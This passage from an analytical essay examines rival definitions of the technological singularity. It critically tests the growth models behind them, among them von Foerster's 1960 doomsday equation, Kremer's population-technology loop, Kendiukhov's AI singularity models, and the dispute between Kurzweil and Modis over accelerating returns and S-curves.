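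The claim that known laws break down matches the singularity in physics, where general relativity stops giving answers. A historical equivalent would require a well-tested theory of technological change from which someone could derive that the theory must fail. Penrose could derive this from general relativity, but forecasters of technology have no comparable theory. Even if they did, its failure would only show a limit of that theory. Most physicists respond to singularities by looking for better physics, and likewise a failure of today's forecasting models would not show that no model could work.

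Taken strictly, the analogy also fits human extinction better than a new era, because the traveller's path ends at the singularity. Vinge and Kurzweil, however, both describe what comes after the technological singularity.

A traveler crossing the horizon of a large black hole would notice no sign of it. For the same to be true of history, people would have to lose the ability to turn back while everything they could observe stayed much as it was. This is possible, but it conflicts with definitions that require a visible upheaval. Fortune (2026) contrasts Kurzweil's version, an unmistakable break, with Altman's, in which the change begins while daily life still seems normal. An unnoticed crossing also conflicts with a breakdown of laws if both are supposed to happen at the same moment, because every known law still works at the horizon. A writer who wants both has to date the breakdown later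 than the crossing.

### Bostrom's unnoticed crossing

Axios' *AI's architects say the next era of human history is here* (2026) reports that Altman said on a podcast in July 2026, "We are now, like, in the singularity." When Business Insider asked several researchers about the claim, Bostrom compared the situation to falling into a black hole. As quoted in The Week, he said that whoever falls in will "glide over the hole's event horizon" and be cut off forever, yet "everything still seems the same as before".

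Bostrom's comparison to an event horizon is apt, because someone who crosses the horizon of a large black hole cannot return and sees no sign of the crossing. The comparison commits him only to the claim that history contains a point of no return, which people may not be able to detect as they pass it. It does not require anything to become infinite or any law to fail.

If Bostrom is right, Altman cannot know from everyday observation that humanity has crossed the event horizon, and a sceptic cannot show that it hasn't by pointing out that life goes on as usual. Marcus's argument about shutting systems off is better because it addresses whether humanity could go back.

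The traveller cannot feel herself cross the horizon, but she may still be able to calculate when she does. She could learn the black hole's mass from the orbits of nearby stars, track her own fall and work out when she passes the horizon's radius of 12.7 million km. Matter that falls in later only enlarges the horizon, so it cannot put her back outside. She can know she has crossed because she has a tested theory of where the horizon lies.

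Someone who claims to know that history has crossed an event horizon needs a tested account of what makes the change irreversible, and evidence that those conditions now hold. Altman's remark provides neither. Faster releases and higher test scores are not enough, just as a traveller falling toward a black hole can't work out where the horizon is from her speed unless she also knows the hole's mass. Without such an account, the claim is a forecast that every future attempt to turn back will fail, which a single success would refute.

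The comparison with an event horizon does not shield claims from being tested when people mean something else by "singularity". The Week reports that Bostrom told Business Insider he sees the "first stirrings" of recursive self-improvement in AI, but that today's models cannot yet keep learning as they work. That is a judgement about what AI systems can do now. Shivam observes in *AI singularity explained* that people can in principle check whether a machine is improving its own successor without human direction.

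## The singularity as growth to infinity in finite time

Taken literally, a technological singularity is a date on which some measure of human progress becomes infinite. Sandberg could name few people, if any, who expect this. But this definition is the only one of his nine that uses the mathematical term exactly, and other definitions use its equations.

The literal definition answers the five questions more clearly than most. It concerns a quantity, such as the number of people or the value of world output, that grows so much faster than exponentially that its formula reaches infinity on a particular date, usually along a hyperbola. That date is the singularity. Until then the future is unusually predictable, because the equation gives a value for every day. The claim fails if the date passes and the quantity is still finite. Observers rarely need to wait that long, because doubling times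 that stop shrinking are already strong evidence against a hyperbola.

### The doomsday equation

The best-known forecast of this kind appeared in *Science* in 1960. In *Doomsday*, von Foerster, Mora and Amiot calculated that the human population would approach infinity on Friday, 13 November 2026, if it kept growing as it had for two thousand years.

Most population models of the time assumed that crowding slows growth. Fruit flies in a milk bottle multiply until they compete for food and space, and their numbers then level off along an S-shaped curve. Von Foerster and colleagues argued that people are different because they communicate. They form coalitions, and in the end the whole population acts like a single player in a game against nature. More people could then mean better living conditions and faster growth. The paper therefore assumed that the percentage growth rate rises with the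 number of people, *N*, which gives

*N = K/τ^k*

Here *τ* is the number of years left until doomsday, and *K* and *k* are constants. The paper fits the constants to 24 estimates of world population from the time of Christ to 1958. The best fit gives *K* = 1.79 × 10¹¹, *k* = 0.990 and a doomsday at 2026.87, give or take 5.5 years. Since *k* is almost 1, the population is roughly 179 billion divided by the number of years left. In the growth equation *dx/dt = a·x^p*, this corresponds to a power *p* of about 2.01.

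The percentage growth rate in this model is 99 divided by the number of years left, and each doubling takes about half the remaining time. For the start of 1960, with 67 years left, the model gives population growth of 1.5 percent a year and a doubling time of 34 years. The next doubling would take 17 years and the one after that eight or nine.

The point 0.87 of the way through a year falls in mid-November. IBTimes UK's *End of the World Prediction* notes that 13 November was also von Foerster's birthday. Choosing Friday the 13th was probably a joke. The margin of error runs from mid-2021 to mid-2032, so the exact day has no statistical meaning.

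The paper is playful elsewhere too. Extrapolated backwards, the formula gives a population of one, a "hypothetical Adam", about 200 billion years ago, long before the universe began. It also calculates how accurately earlier rulers could have predicted doomsday using the same formula and the evidence of their own day. Charlemagne could have predicted it to within 300 years, Elizabeth I to within 110 and Napoleon to within 30.

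But the paper was meant seriously, as part of a debate about whether governments should limit population growth. Pessimists warned of famine. Von Foerster and colleagues disagreed, because technology had kept food supplies up with population for a hundred generations, and predicted that their descendants would instead be "squeezed to death". They therefore proposed a control mechanism, a "peoplo-stat", that would halve the birth rate and reduce the average family to just over two children. The forecast was a warning about what would happen without such control, and the word "if" in its subtitle makes it conditional. They answered critics in 1962 with a paper whose title, as Umpleby lists it in *Papers on World Population*, contrasts "projections" with "forecasts".

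This defence only partly succeeds. A conditional statement is not refuted when its condition fails, but the paper also predicted "with considerable confidence" that technology would remain adequate for at least three more generations, and it said that controlling births would be extraordinarily difficult. It did not predict that birth rates would fall in most of the world without any global control mechanism.

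### How the population left the curve

The formula gives a world population of 479 billion for 1 July 2026, while the United Nations projection for that day, as reproduced in Statistics Times' *World population* (2026), is 8.30 billion. The U.S. Census Bureau's *World Population Day* (2026) projects 8.2 billion for the same month. Popular Science's *In 1960, scientists predicted the world would end on November 13, 2026* (2026), published a month before the predicted date, put the population at around 8.3 billion.

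| Year | Population on the 1960 curve (billions) | Growth rate on the curve | Actual population (billions, rounded) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 2.8 | 1.5% | 3.0 |
| 1975 | 3.6 | 1.9% | 4.1 |
| 1987 | 4.7 | 2.5% | 5.0 |
| 2000 | 6.9 | 3.7% | 6.2 |
| 2020 | 26.6 | 14% | 7.8 |
| July 2026 | 479 | 268% | 8.3 |

The forecast fails even if doomsday is moved to mid-2032, the latest date within the margin of error. With the other constants unchanged, there should already have been about 31 billion people in July 2026.

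For nearly three decades after 1960, the forecast looked accurate, or even slightly low. In 1987 the systems theorist Stuart Umpleby published "World Population: Still Ahead of Schedule", and the table shows that he was right. But the mathematical biologist Joel Cohen told Popular Science that von Foerster "got the picture right just as that picture ceased to be right". According to IBTimes UK, the growth rate peaked at about 2.3 percent in 1963, three years after the forecast was published, though the population did not drop below the curve until about 1993.

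The thirty-year delay shows that comparing totals is a slow way to test a forecast of this kind. In the 1960s the population was growing faster than the curve required, so it built up a lead that took decades to disappear. The growth rate shows the failure much earlier, because hyperbolic growth requires the rate to keep rising, and it fell from 1963 onwards. It is expected to be about 0.83 percent in 2026.

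The failure also shows that a close fit to past data guarantees little about the future. The curve typically missed the estimates by about 7 percent, over a period that included several technological revolutions. But the 24 estimates contained no information about contraception, schooling for girls or the cost of raising children in cities, which are among the reasons people later had smaller families.

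### More people, more ideas, more people

Von Foerster and colleagues used coalitions to justify their equation but didn't explain how a larger coalition produces faster growth. The economist Michael Kremer supplied a mechanism in a 1993 paper on population and technology from one million BC to 1990. The simplest form of his model needs only three assumptions.

The first is about output, which for most of history was mainly food:

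*Y = A·P^α*

*Y* is output, *A* is the level of technology and *P* is the population. The power *α* lies between 0 and 1 because the amount of land is fixed, so each extra worker adds less than the one before. Output per person is therefore *A·P^(α−1)*, which falls as the land becomes crowded.

Kremer took the second assumption from Thomas Malthus. When people have more than they need to subsist, their numbers grow, and when they have less, their numbers shrink. The population therefore settles at the size where output per person equals the subsistence level *ȳ*. Solving for that size gives

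*P = (A/ȳ)^(1/(1−α))*

If *α* is 2/3, the exponent is 3, and technology that is 1 percent better supports about 3 percent more people.

The last assumption concerns ideas. Everyone has the same small chance of thinking of something useful, and once one person has thought of it everybody can use it. Twice as many people will then have twice as many ideas, so technology improves at a percentage rate proportional to the population, *g·P*, where *g* is a constant. Since the population grows 1/(1−*α*) times as fast as technology in percentage terms,

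*dP/dt = (g/(1−α))·P²*

This is the growth equation with *p* = 2, almost exactly the power that fitted the data in 1960. Growth reaches infinity in finite time because population and technology increase each other. Technology would grow only exponentially if the population were fixed, and the population wouldn't grow at all if technology were fixed. Kendiukhov (2020) makes this point about Kremer's model in *A Finite-Time Technological Singularity Model With Artificial Intelligence Self-Improvement* and shows that it holds more widely.

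Kremer also had evidence from comparing isolated regions, which did not depend on the shape of one curve. When the ice melted about 12,000 years ago, rising seas cut the Old World, the Americas, Australia and Tasmania off from each other. If more people have more ideas, the larger regions should have advanced faster. By 1500, the larger a region was, the more advanced its technology and the denser its population. This supports the mechanism somewhat, but four or five regions are a very small sample, and they also differed in climate and in the animals and plants that people could domesticate.

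The loop broke at the Malthusian step, because more output no longer automatically produced more people. Once incomes had risen far enough, people used further gains to live better rather than to have more children, and Kremer's fuller model allows for this. More researchers may still produce more ideas. The obvious way to restore the infinity is to replace people with something that output can still buy, such as machines.

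### Loops without population growth

Suppose *Y* is the size of the economy and *A* the level of artificial intelligence, and both grow at a speed proportional to *Y* times *A*. A richer economy invests more in AI, and better AI makes the economy more productive. If either stayed constant, the other would grow exponentially. If both start at 1 and the constant of proportionality is 0.02, they share the same value *x*, which follows *dx/dt = 0.02x²* and becomes infinite in year 50. Kendiukhov gives these equations to show that a finite-time singularity doesn't require AI that is smarter than its designers. Any set of factors that multiply each other in this way can produce one.

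The computer scientist Ray Solomonoff published an early version in 1985. He considered an effective community of computer scientists, some human and some machines. Spending on AI adds machine members, and how many a given sum buys depends on the price of computing. If that price falls by a constant percentage each year, the community grows exponentially but remains finite. But if a larger community also makes the price fall faster, in proportion to its size, the community reaches infinity at a finite date even if the budget never grows.

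The economists Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones distinguish two kinds of economic singularity in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*. In the first, the growth rate rises without limit, but output stays finite at every date. In the second, output becomes infinite in finite time.

Full automation of production could lead to the first kind. Suppose machines do all the work, a machine worth $100 produces $30 of output a year, and people invest a fifth of output in more machines. Ignoring wear, the stock of machines then grows by 6 percent a year. If technology improves at a steady 2 percent a year, each machine produces twice as much after 35 years, and the stock grows by 12 percent a year. After 70 years it grows by 24 percent. Because the growth rate grows exponentially, output follows a double exponential, which never reaches infinity. For the second kind, machines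 must also speed up the improvement of technology strongly enough. An economist can therefore forecast a "singularity" without claiming that output will literally become infinite.

Aghion and his co-authors also explain that a bottleneck might prevent both. If production needs many different tasks and people must still do an essential one, output can't grow much faster than their capacity to do it, however cheap the other tasks become.

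Growth to infinity could also come from combination. Inventors often make new things by combining old ones, and the number of possible combinations grows exponentially with the number of elements. Ten elements have 1,023 combinations and twenty have over a million. Bellina, De Marzo and Loreto (2025), in *Modelling Singularities in Macroevolution*, assume that some fraction of the possible combinations succeeds and derive a finite-time singularity from this. They also derive hyperbolic population growth by counting pairs of people. The number of pairs is proportional to *N*², which gives the right equation, but their interpretation of the pairs as potential parents is doubtful, because people in a country with ten times as many inhabitants do not have ten times as many children each. Kremer's explanation, which is based on ideas, is more plausible.

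The same theory produces no singularity for American patents, the most direct measure of invention that Bellina and colleagues use. Patents have grown exponentially since about 1860. In this theory, inventors combine technologies, which the patent office lists under separate codes, and the number of codes grew linearly for most of the period. When new technologies arrive at a steady rate, their combinations, however numerous, grow only exponentially.

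### How far the dates move

People who fit the same kind of curve to similar data don't get even roughly the same date for a finite-time singularity, so their forecasts are worth little. Bellina and colleagues fitted their equations to several series and compared the results with earlier estimates.

| Quantity | Earlier date | Date in the new fit |
|---|---|---|
| World population | 2026 | 2084 |
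| World output | 2005 (output per person) | 2048 |
| 27 milestones, from the Milky Way to the internet | 2029 | 2058 |
| 20 transitions in life and civilisation | 2027 | 2016 |

Two of these dates had passed when the study came out. Bellina and colleagues treat the closeness of 2005 to the 2008 financial crisis as a coincidence. They attribute the 2016 date to where their data series ends, and warn that it depends strongly on that choice. Their margins are about 18 years for the first list of events and 3 for the second.

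The stated margin is only about seven months for population and about five for output. Both margins are far too small. If output were exactly proportional to the square of population, as the study assumes, the two would have to become infinite on the same day, but the fitted dates are 36 years apart. The margins describe how well the data determine the equation's constants if the equation is correct, and leave out the much larger uncertainty about whether it is.

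The population date of 2084 comes from a curve fitted to data from the year 1000 to 2020 and forced through the 2020 total. Because growth had been slowing for decades by then, this curve reaches infinity later than the one from 1960. It still predicts an increase of about 120 million people in the first year, well above the actual average of about 75 million a year from 2020 to 2023. The United Nations (2024) expects the world's population to peak at around 10.3 billion in the mid-2080s and then decline, so the fitted singularity falls at about the time when growth is expected to stop.

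Bellina and colleagues themselves warn against relying on such dates. They cite the remark about Charlemagne in support, but misread its 300-year margin of error as a prediction that doomsday would come 300 years after his time. Their better argument, like Ord's, is that real systems change in separate steps. In the stepwise version of their milestone model, the next milestones come in about 2045 and 2065, and nothing special happens in 2058.

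If the fitted population equation adds people once a year instead of continuously, the population never becomes infinite, but the forecast is no more believable. The equation still gives more than 150 billion people in 2084 and a total with more than 30 digits a decade later.

Random shocks can also change the date of the singularity. Kendiukhov simulated hyperbolic growth with random shocks whose size rose along with the quantity. The singularity came after 25 periods without shocks, but after about 26, 85 and 180 periods in three runs with them. In some runs it did not come within the 200 periods simulated. Shocks that were large compared with the underlying growth could delay the singularity beyond any reasonable time. They could also make a hyperbolic process look exponential.

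In *Modeling the Human Trajectory* (2020), the researcher David Roodman included shocks in the growth model he fitted to estimates of world output from 10,000 BC to 2019. The model therefore produces a range of possible futures instead of a single curve. In the median future, output becomes infinite in 2047. Roodman, who did not expect an infinite economy, took the result as a sign that the processes behind long-run growth are unstable and that his equation had left something out, such as limits on natural resources.

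His date is close to Bellina and colleagues' 2048, but this is weak confirmation because both rely on similar estimates of world output in the distant past, when nobody measured it. The economist Robin Hanson interprets much the same history as a few long periods of exponential growth, each faster than the last. A smooth hyperbola fitted to such a series would be an artefact.

In 2015 the economist William Nordhaus tested whether an economic singularity was approaching by looking for signs of it in economic data, rather than by extrapolating a single curve. If machines are taking over from workers, for example, capital should be earning a rising share of national income and productivity growth should be speeding up. Kendiukhov reports that most of the tests indicated that the singularity is not near. However, Nordhaus used "singularity" to mean a large acceleration of growth, whether or not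 growth reaches infinity. His results therefore count against an imminent singularity of either kind, but they can't rule out a later one, because the early part of a hyperbola looks like ordinary growth.

### Weak and strong singularities

In a 2020 paper, Kendiukhov proposes two definitions of the singularity for artificial intelligence. A *weak* singularity occurs when machine intelligence exceeds human intelligence, and a *strong* singularity occurs when machine intelligence approaches infinity in finite time. A weak singularity can occur without any acceleration, as in Sandberg's linear takeover.

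Kendiukhov prefers the strong definition because it requires no agreement about thresholds. People disagree about how to measure intelligence and what counts as the human level, but if the measure goes to infinity, it passes every level. In his view, showing that a strong singularity will happen therefore shows that every other kind will happen too.

In Kendiukhov's basic model, humans design the machines at first, and machine intelligence grows exponentially. When the machines reach the human level, they take over the design work and growth becomes hyperbolic. He measures machine intelligence by processor performance and assumes that it doubles every 18 months. If humans are 100 times ahead in 2019, the machines need about ten years to catch up. The hyperbolic stage then takes a little over two years, whatever the size of the original gap, so the strong singularity comes around 2031.

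He calls this an illustration and says it is probably too early. The factor of 100 comes from comparing a supercomputer that performed about 10¹⁷ operations per second with a median estimate of 10¹⁹ for the brain. Estimates for the brain run from 3 × 10¹³ to 10²⁵. The model gives a date of about 2061 if the highest estimate is used. Under the lowest, supercomputers overtook the brain around 2001 and should have reached infinite performance by 2004. Defenders of the model can reply, as Kendiukhov does in another context, that matching the brain's computing power is not the same as matching its intelligence. If so, processor performance is the wrong measure of *A*, and there is no basis for either the ten years or the two.

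The choice of measure also undermines the claim that a strong singularity brings every other kind with it. Infinite processor speed, for example, would not amount to infinite intelligence. Only a measure whose higher values eventually bring every human ability would support the claim, and choosing such a measure reopens the disagreement about what intelligence is.

Kendiukhov accepts that physical limits exclude an infinite level of intelligence, so no strong singularity will literally occur. He suggests that a very large intelligence explosion could be equivalent to one in practice. But that requires a threshold for how large is large enough, and the strong definition was supposed to avoid thresholds. The weak definition is better for testing a forecast because the event it describes is at least possible, although it needs an agreed test of human-level performance, which is difficult to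 design.

### Infinity as a refutation

An infinite result can be a reason to reject the model, as the economist Robert Solow argued in 1994 about theories in which investment has increasing returns. Suppose output is proportional to capital raised to the power 1.05 instead of 1, a difference too small for most data to reveal. If capital starts out growing by 10 percent a year, it becomes infinite after 1/(0.05 × 0.10) = 200 years. Solow thought this absurd enough to count against the assumption of increasing returns.

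Economists who build growth models usually choose assumptions that keep output finite. Kendiukhov notes that explosive models were unpopular partly because they lacked evidence and partly because they need returns that don't diminish. In 1995, Charles Jones pointed out that the number of researchers had risen greatly over the preceding decades but the growth rate of advanced economies had not. If more researchers led to proportionally faster growth, as in Kremer's simple loop, growth should have sped up.

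The argument from absurdity shows only that the equation cannot hold all the way to the singular date. The equation may still be accurate for a long time before then, just as Newton's theory is excellent for planets despite its infinities at a point mass. An economy could follow a hyperbola until output had grown a thousandfold and then level off. Solow's argument would be correct, but the world would still have changed beyond recognition. The case against a coming explosion therefore has to rest, rather than on the infinity, on evidence about the present feedback, such as Jones's observation about researchers.

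### Infinity as a change of regime

The physicists Anders Johansen and Didier Sornette take the opposite view of the same equations. In their 2001 study of population, output and stock markets, they accept that nothing in nature becomes infinite, but argue that singularities in a model "foreshadow an important transition or change of regime" (quoted in Kendiukhov). They compare this to phase transitions such as the boiling of water. They found that the long-run growth of both population and the economy pointed to a critical date of about 2052, plus or minus ten years.

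Someone who reads the infinity this way can still predict that the quantity will leave the curve before the singular date. With hyperbolic growth, this deadline is surprisingly precise. Suppose someone in 1960 assumed that the Earth could hold at most 10 billion people. The curve reaches that number in 2008. If the limit were 100 billion, the curve would reach it in early 2025. A tenfold disagreement about the limit changes the deadline by only 17 years, because the curve rises so steeply near the end. With exponential growth of 2 percent a year, the same disagreement would change it by about 115 years.

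That prediction came true for population, and it would have come true almost whatever happened. Famine, plague, nuclear war or smaller families would each have taken the population off the curve. No one in 1960 could have used the equation to predict which of these to expect, or even whether the new regime would be better or worse than the old one.

They also couldn't use it to predict when the change would come, only that it would come before the singular date. The population growth rate began to fall 64 years before von Foerster's doomsday and about 90 years before the central date of Johansen and Sornette. Bellina and colleagues explain that growth usually ends because of some outside factor, such as a shortage of resources or a change in what people want, and these equations leave such factors out. The singular date depends only on the constants that describe growth before the change.

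The comparison with boiling water hides this gap. Physicists can predict the temperature at which water boils, and know that it becomes steam, because they have measured both sides of the transition many times. Forecasters have only one series of data for world history, all of it from before the supposed transition. To predict more than that the growth can't continue, they need a theory of what will stop it and what will replace it.

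In a 2007 study of cities, Luis Bettencourt, Geoffrey West and their colleagues found that when a city doubles in size, wages, patents and some other measures more than double. These measures grow roughly as population to the power 1.15, so a city twice as large produces about 11 percent more per person. If a city's growth draws on this output, it follows a growth equation with *p* greater than 1 and has a finite-time singularity. Before the singular date, the city runs short of resources and faces collapse unless a major innovation changes the conditions and starts a new cycle of growth.

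This regime-change theory specifies what runs out and what has to happen. It also predicts that innovations must come faster and faster, because a larger city starts each cycle closer to its next singularity. Historians could check this prediction against the actual intervals between major innovations, provided they decided beforehand which innovations count.

But the theory still reaches an infinity in finite time, now in the number of cycles. Suppose a city doubles in size in each cycle while the constants of its growth equation stay the same. With a power of 1.15, each cycle is about 10 percent shorter than the one before, so infinitely many cycles fit into roughly ten times the length of the first. Before that time is up, people would have to produce major innovations every year, then every day, then every second. The sequence of regime changes must also end, and the theory gives a deadline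 for this but doesn't cover what would happen afterward.

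## The singularity as accelerating technological change

Kurzweil (2001), in *The Law of Accelerating Returns*, describes the singularity as technological change so fast and deep that it ruptures human history. He says growth rates stay finite throughout, though the change looks infinite to people whose minds have not sped up with it. He thinks technology follows a curve steep enough to transform human life within decades, yet smooth enough for forecasters to extrapolate.

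### The law of accelerating returns

Kurzweil's law holds that progress speeds up because people use the tools from one stage of technology to build the next. They also spend more on developing a technology as it becomes more cost-effective, which makes the speed-up itself faster. Any single method, such as shrinking the transistors on a chip, eventually reaches its limits, so its progress follows an S-shaped curve. Engineers then switch to another method. Kurzweil counts five in computing since 1890: electromechanical calculators, relays, vacuum tubes, transistors and integrated circuits. He expected the shrinking of transistors to end by 2019 and three-dimensional circuits to take over.

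Sandberg sets out the equations. Let *W* be the world's knowledge of how to build computers and *V* the computing power that a dollar buys. Better knowledge gives better computers, and better computers add to knowledge faster:

*V = c₁·W* and *dW/dt = c₂·V*

Together these give *dW/dt = c₁c₂·W*, which is exponential growth. Kurzweil then lets spending on computing grow exponentially too, at a rate *n*, and makes knowledge grow in proportion to all the computing that people buy:

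*dW/dt = k·e^(nt)·W*

Here *k* is the rate at which knowledge grows at the start. The solution is a double exponential:

*W = W₀·exp((k/n)·(e^(nt) − 1))*

If knowledge starts out growing by 20 percent a year and spending grows by 5 percent, knowledge will be growing by about 40 percent a year after 14 years and 80 percent after 28.

Kurzweil prints a different solution, an exponential of *t* squared, whose growth rate rises by a constant amount each year instead of a constant percentage. The slip doesn't affect his dates, because the formula he fits to the data is a true double exponential. He plotted 49 machines from the twentieth century and found that computing speed per dollar doubled every three years between 1910 and 1950, every two years until 1966, and about every year by 2001. If *C* is the number of calculations per second that $1,000 buys, his formula is

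*log₁₀ C = 6 × 3.4^((year − 1900)/100) − 11*

On this curve, the doubling time falls from about four years in 1900 to a little over one year in 2000 and eight months in 2045. The growth rate doubles about every 57 years.

Sandberg asks why spending on computers should grow at a fixed rate of its own, since better computers make the economy richer and a richer economy can spend more on computers. If spending rose in proportion to knowledge, the equation would reach infinity at a finite date. Kurzweil resisted this conclusion in a discussion with Vinge and the roboticist Hans Moravec. He argued that a network with twice as many users serves twice as many people, but its value to each of them rises only with the logarithm of its size. This gives double exponential growth, which does not reach infinity at any finite date. He also ruled out anything faster because he thought infinite information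 was very unlikely. That unlikelihood is a reason to distrust a hyperbola near its end, but it is not evidence of how spending responds to better computers.

### What 2029 and 2045 refer to

Kurzweil defines the singularity by the pace of change, but his two best-known dates refer to levels of ability. *Machines of Loving Grace* (2025) quotes his prediction that by 2029 an AI will be able to "do everything that any human being ...". He predicts that by 2045 people will have multiplied their "effective intelligence a billion fold" by merging with machines, an event he calls the Singularity. In his 2024 book, *The Singularity Is Nearer*, he kept both dates but wrote of intelligence growing millions of times over.

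A billionfold increase has to be measured in some unit, and the computing power of a brain is the closest to Kurzweil's own method. He estimates that a brain has 100 billion neurons with 1,000 connections each, and that each connection performs 200 calculations per second, for a total of 2 × 10¹⁶ calculations per second. In 2001 he expected $1,000 to buy that much computing power around 2023, and as much as all human brains combined around 2049. His formula implies that $1,000 will buy the equivalent of about 120 million brains in 2045, so the equivalent of a billion brains would cost about $8,000. Kurzweil says hardware is necessary but not sufficient for human-level intelligence, so these dates are for computing capacity, not for what anyone will be able to do with it.

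Under Kurzweil's 2001 definition, the singularity could arrive by 2045 without anyone merging with a machine, provided technology was changing faster than anyone could follow. His forecast for 2045 would still fail, because it includes the merger. By 2012 his definition was closer to his forecast. In a reply printed with Modis's *Why the Singularity Cannot Happen*, he gave a future merger that greatly enhances human intellect as "a primary definition" of the singularity.

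### Commitments of the definition

Someone who expects a singularity of accelerating change needs a quantity to measure, and Kurzweil's is calculations per second per constant dollar. The quantity has to follow a regular curve and stay on it when one technology replaces another. If it does, people can forecast it decades ahead. Accelerating change is therefore nearly the opposite of the claim that the future becomes unpredictable, even though Kurzweil's word "rupture" suggests unpredictability. He points out that the growth of the internet in the 1990s surprised people who expected linear growth, but anyone who had plotted the number of connected computers on a logarithmic scale could have predicted it.

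The replacement of one technology by another is the hardest part of Kurzweil's law to test. If progress stalls for a few years, the law may have failed, or one S-curve may be ending just before the next begins. Kurzweil sets no limit on how long such a pause can last, so no pause can refute the claim that some new technology will eventually restore the trend. A testable claim would be that the cost of a calculation will never take more than five years to halve.

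### Why the curve has no knee

Kurzweil also describes the singularity as the "nearly vertical phase" of exponential growth, and elsewhere he writes of the "knee" where a curve turns sharply upwards. An exponential has no such place. If *x = e^(rt)*, then moving *s* years along the curve gives

*e^(r(t+s)) = e^(rs) · e^(rt)*

On an exponential curve, a later stretch is an earlier stretch of the same duration multiplied by a constant, so the two look identical if you rescale the vertical axis.

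If a quantity doubles every year, a graph of it from 2000 to 2020 looks nearly flat until about 2015, when the quantity is at 3 percent of its final height, and then shoots up. A graph from 2020 to 2040 looks the same, but with the turning point near 2035. The apparent turning point therefore depends on which years are plotted. Modis makes the same objection and adds that an exponential is a straight line on a logarithmic scale. A double exponential does curve upward on that scale, but its logarithm is itself an exponential, so it has no fixed turning point there either.

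Kurzweil's chessboard story has the same problem. An inventor asks an emperor for one grain of rice on the first square, two on the second, four on the third, and so on. Kurzweil says that the trouble starts in the second half of the board, and that computing had reached about that point in 2001, after 32 doublings. But every square holds one grain more than all the earlier squares combined, so no square is special. The trouble starts when the total exceeds the emperor's supply of rice, and the square where that happens depends on how much rice he has.

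He also writes that progress in the twenty-first century will equal about 20,000 years of progress at the 2001 rate, almost a thousand times as much as in the twentieth. (He gets 20,000 by applying the rate at the end of each decade to the whole decade. Smooth doubling would give about 14,800.) If the rate of progress doubles every decade, though, every century brings 1,024 times as much progress as the one before, so the twentieth century would also have brought 1,024 times as much as the nineteenth.

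Setting a date requires a threshold from outside the curve, such as the computing power of a brain. Kurzweil says that even a large error in his estimate for the brain would move his dates by relatively few years. He is partly right, since his formula gives 2015 for the lowest brain estimate that Kendiukhov cites and 2046 for the highest. That 31-year gap is small given that the estimates differ by a factor of more than a hundred billion, but one date puts the event in the past and the other puts it decades away.

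### Milestones and S-curves

Kurzweil's other evidence is a history of milestones that come closer and closer together. The physicist Modis had compiled a list of 28, from the Big Bang to the internet. Singularity Weblog's *Ultimate Constraint and the Probability of Singularity* notes that Modis drew on thirteen sources, including himself. Kurzweil plotted the same data and concluded that the rate of major shifts doubles every decade.

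Shrinking gaps between milestones can also come from the way people remember history. Sandberg warns that recent events are better documented and seem more dramatic, and that it is easy to pick events that fit the pattern. Suppose chroniclers keep one event from the last ten years, one from the 90 years before that and one from the 900 before that. Their list will show events speeding up roughly tenfold at each stage even if nothing sped up, whatever century they wrote in. The gaps also depend on how events are grouped. Modis counts modern physics, radio, electricity, the car and the aeroplane as a single milestone, but puts the domestication of fire and techniques for starting it in separate ones.

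In 2001, Kurzweil applied his law to "all of technology, indeed to any true evolutionary process". In his 2012 reply to Modis, he stated it only for the capacity and price-performance of information technologies. The narrower law doesn't depend on the milestones, since anyone can measure the price of computing without judging which events mattered in history. But it no longer covers medicine, energy or the economy, which would also have to change quickly for a singularity to transform all of human life.

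Modis thinks the exponentials are the early parts of S-curves. He puts the inflexion point for the history of change around 1990. If he is right, change is already slowing, and the baby-boom generation will have seen more change than any generation before or after it.

Modis (2020), in *Forecasting the Growth of Complexity and Change*, compared the two curves with later events. The exponential required new milestones in 2008, 2015 and 2018, and he found none. The S-curve puts the next one at around 2033. Modis himself decided what counted as a milestone, which weakens this evidence. A defender of the exponential could nominate the smartphone. Modis also suggests that the 2033 milestone could be a cluster of advances in AI, robotics and biotechnology, so a breakthrough in AI would not by itself favour either curve.

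Modis's argument about the height of the ceiling is less convincing. An S-curve differs from the matching exponential by 15 percent once it reaches 13 percent of its ceiling, so a trend that still looks exponential has at least a sevenfold rise ahead of it. To set an upper limit on further growth, Modis assumes that nothing can seriously affect society before reaching about a tenth of its ceiling. He supports this with an analogy to tree seedlings, which rabbits can eat while they are small, and with the cases of American oil, transistors and world population. He concludes that the trends Kurzweil relies on can grow only about tenfold more.

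One of his own examples shows that early data can be a poor guide to where growth will level off. He gets a ceiling of less than 10 billion when he fits an S-curve to the world's population since 1900, but 1,750 billion, give or take 75 percent, when he uses estimates since the time of Christ.

Kurzweil replies that he always said each technology follows an S-curve, and that only the chain of technologies is exponential. Modis answers that the chain also follows an S-curve and levels off. Kurzweil accepts that there is a limit, but he calculates from the physics of computation that computers could still improve by a factor of trillions. The two therefore disagree about how much more computers can improve. Modis's tenfold limit allows between three and four more doublings, while a trillionfold improvement would take about 40. They use different measures of computing, so neither figure directly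 disproves the other, but a trend that doubles ten more times would exceed Modis's limit.

Modis also offers a way to estimate how near the top a chain of S-curves is. He calculates that technologies last longest around the middle of the larger curve and are replaced sooner near either end. He imagines a worker who loads boxes of computers and notices that the names on them change three times as often as before. The worker could conclude that the technology is about 87 percent exhausted. But Modis's calculations give equally short lifetimes at 13 percent, when most of the growth is still to come. Kurzweil could therefore read the same boxes as a sign of acceleration. To choose between the two readings, one would need to know whether the lifetimes had once been longer.

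### Technology as more than one quantity

Richard Jones raises a more basic objection on Soft Machines, that no single number can describe technological progress in general. Kurzweil can avoid this objection by talking only about computing, but a singularity in human life has to involve more than computing.

How much technology has grown overall depends on how one combines the growth of individual technologies. Suppose there are just two, both at level 1, and one doubles every year while the other never improves. After ten years the first is at 1,024. Technology has then grown about 500-fold by the ordinary average of the two levels, but 32-fold by the geometric average, which multiplies the levels and takes the square root. If every product needs both technologies in equal amounts, the useful level is still 1, so technology has not grown at all.

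Fast progress in one component often adds less and less to the whole, as Robin Hanson illustrates in IEEE Spectrum's *Economics Of The Singularity* (2008). Computing power per dollar doubles every couple of years, yet people who use computers for word processing and spreadsheets notice little improvement from one generation to the next.

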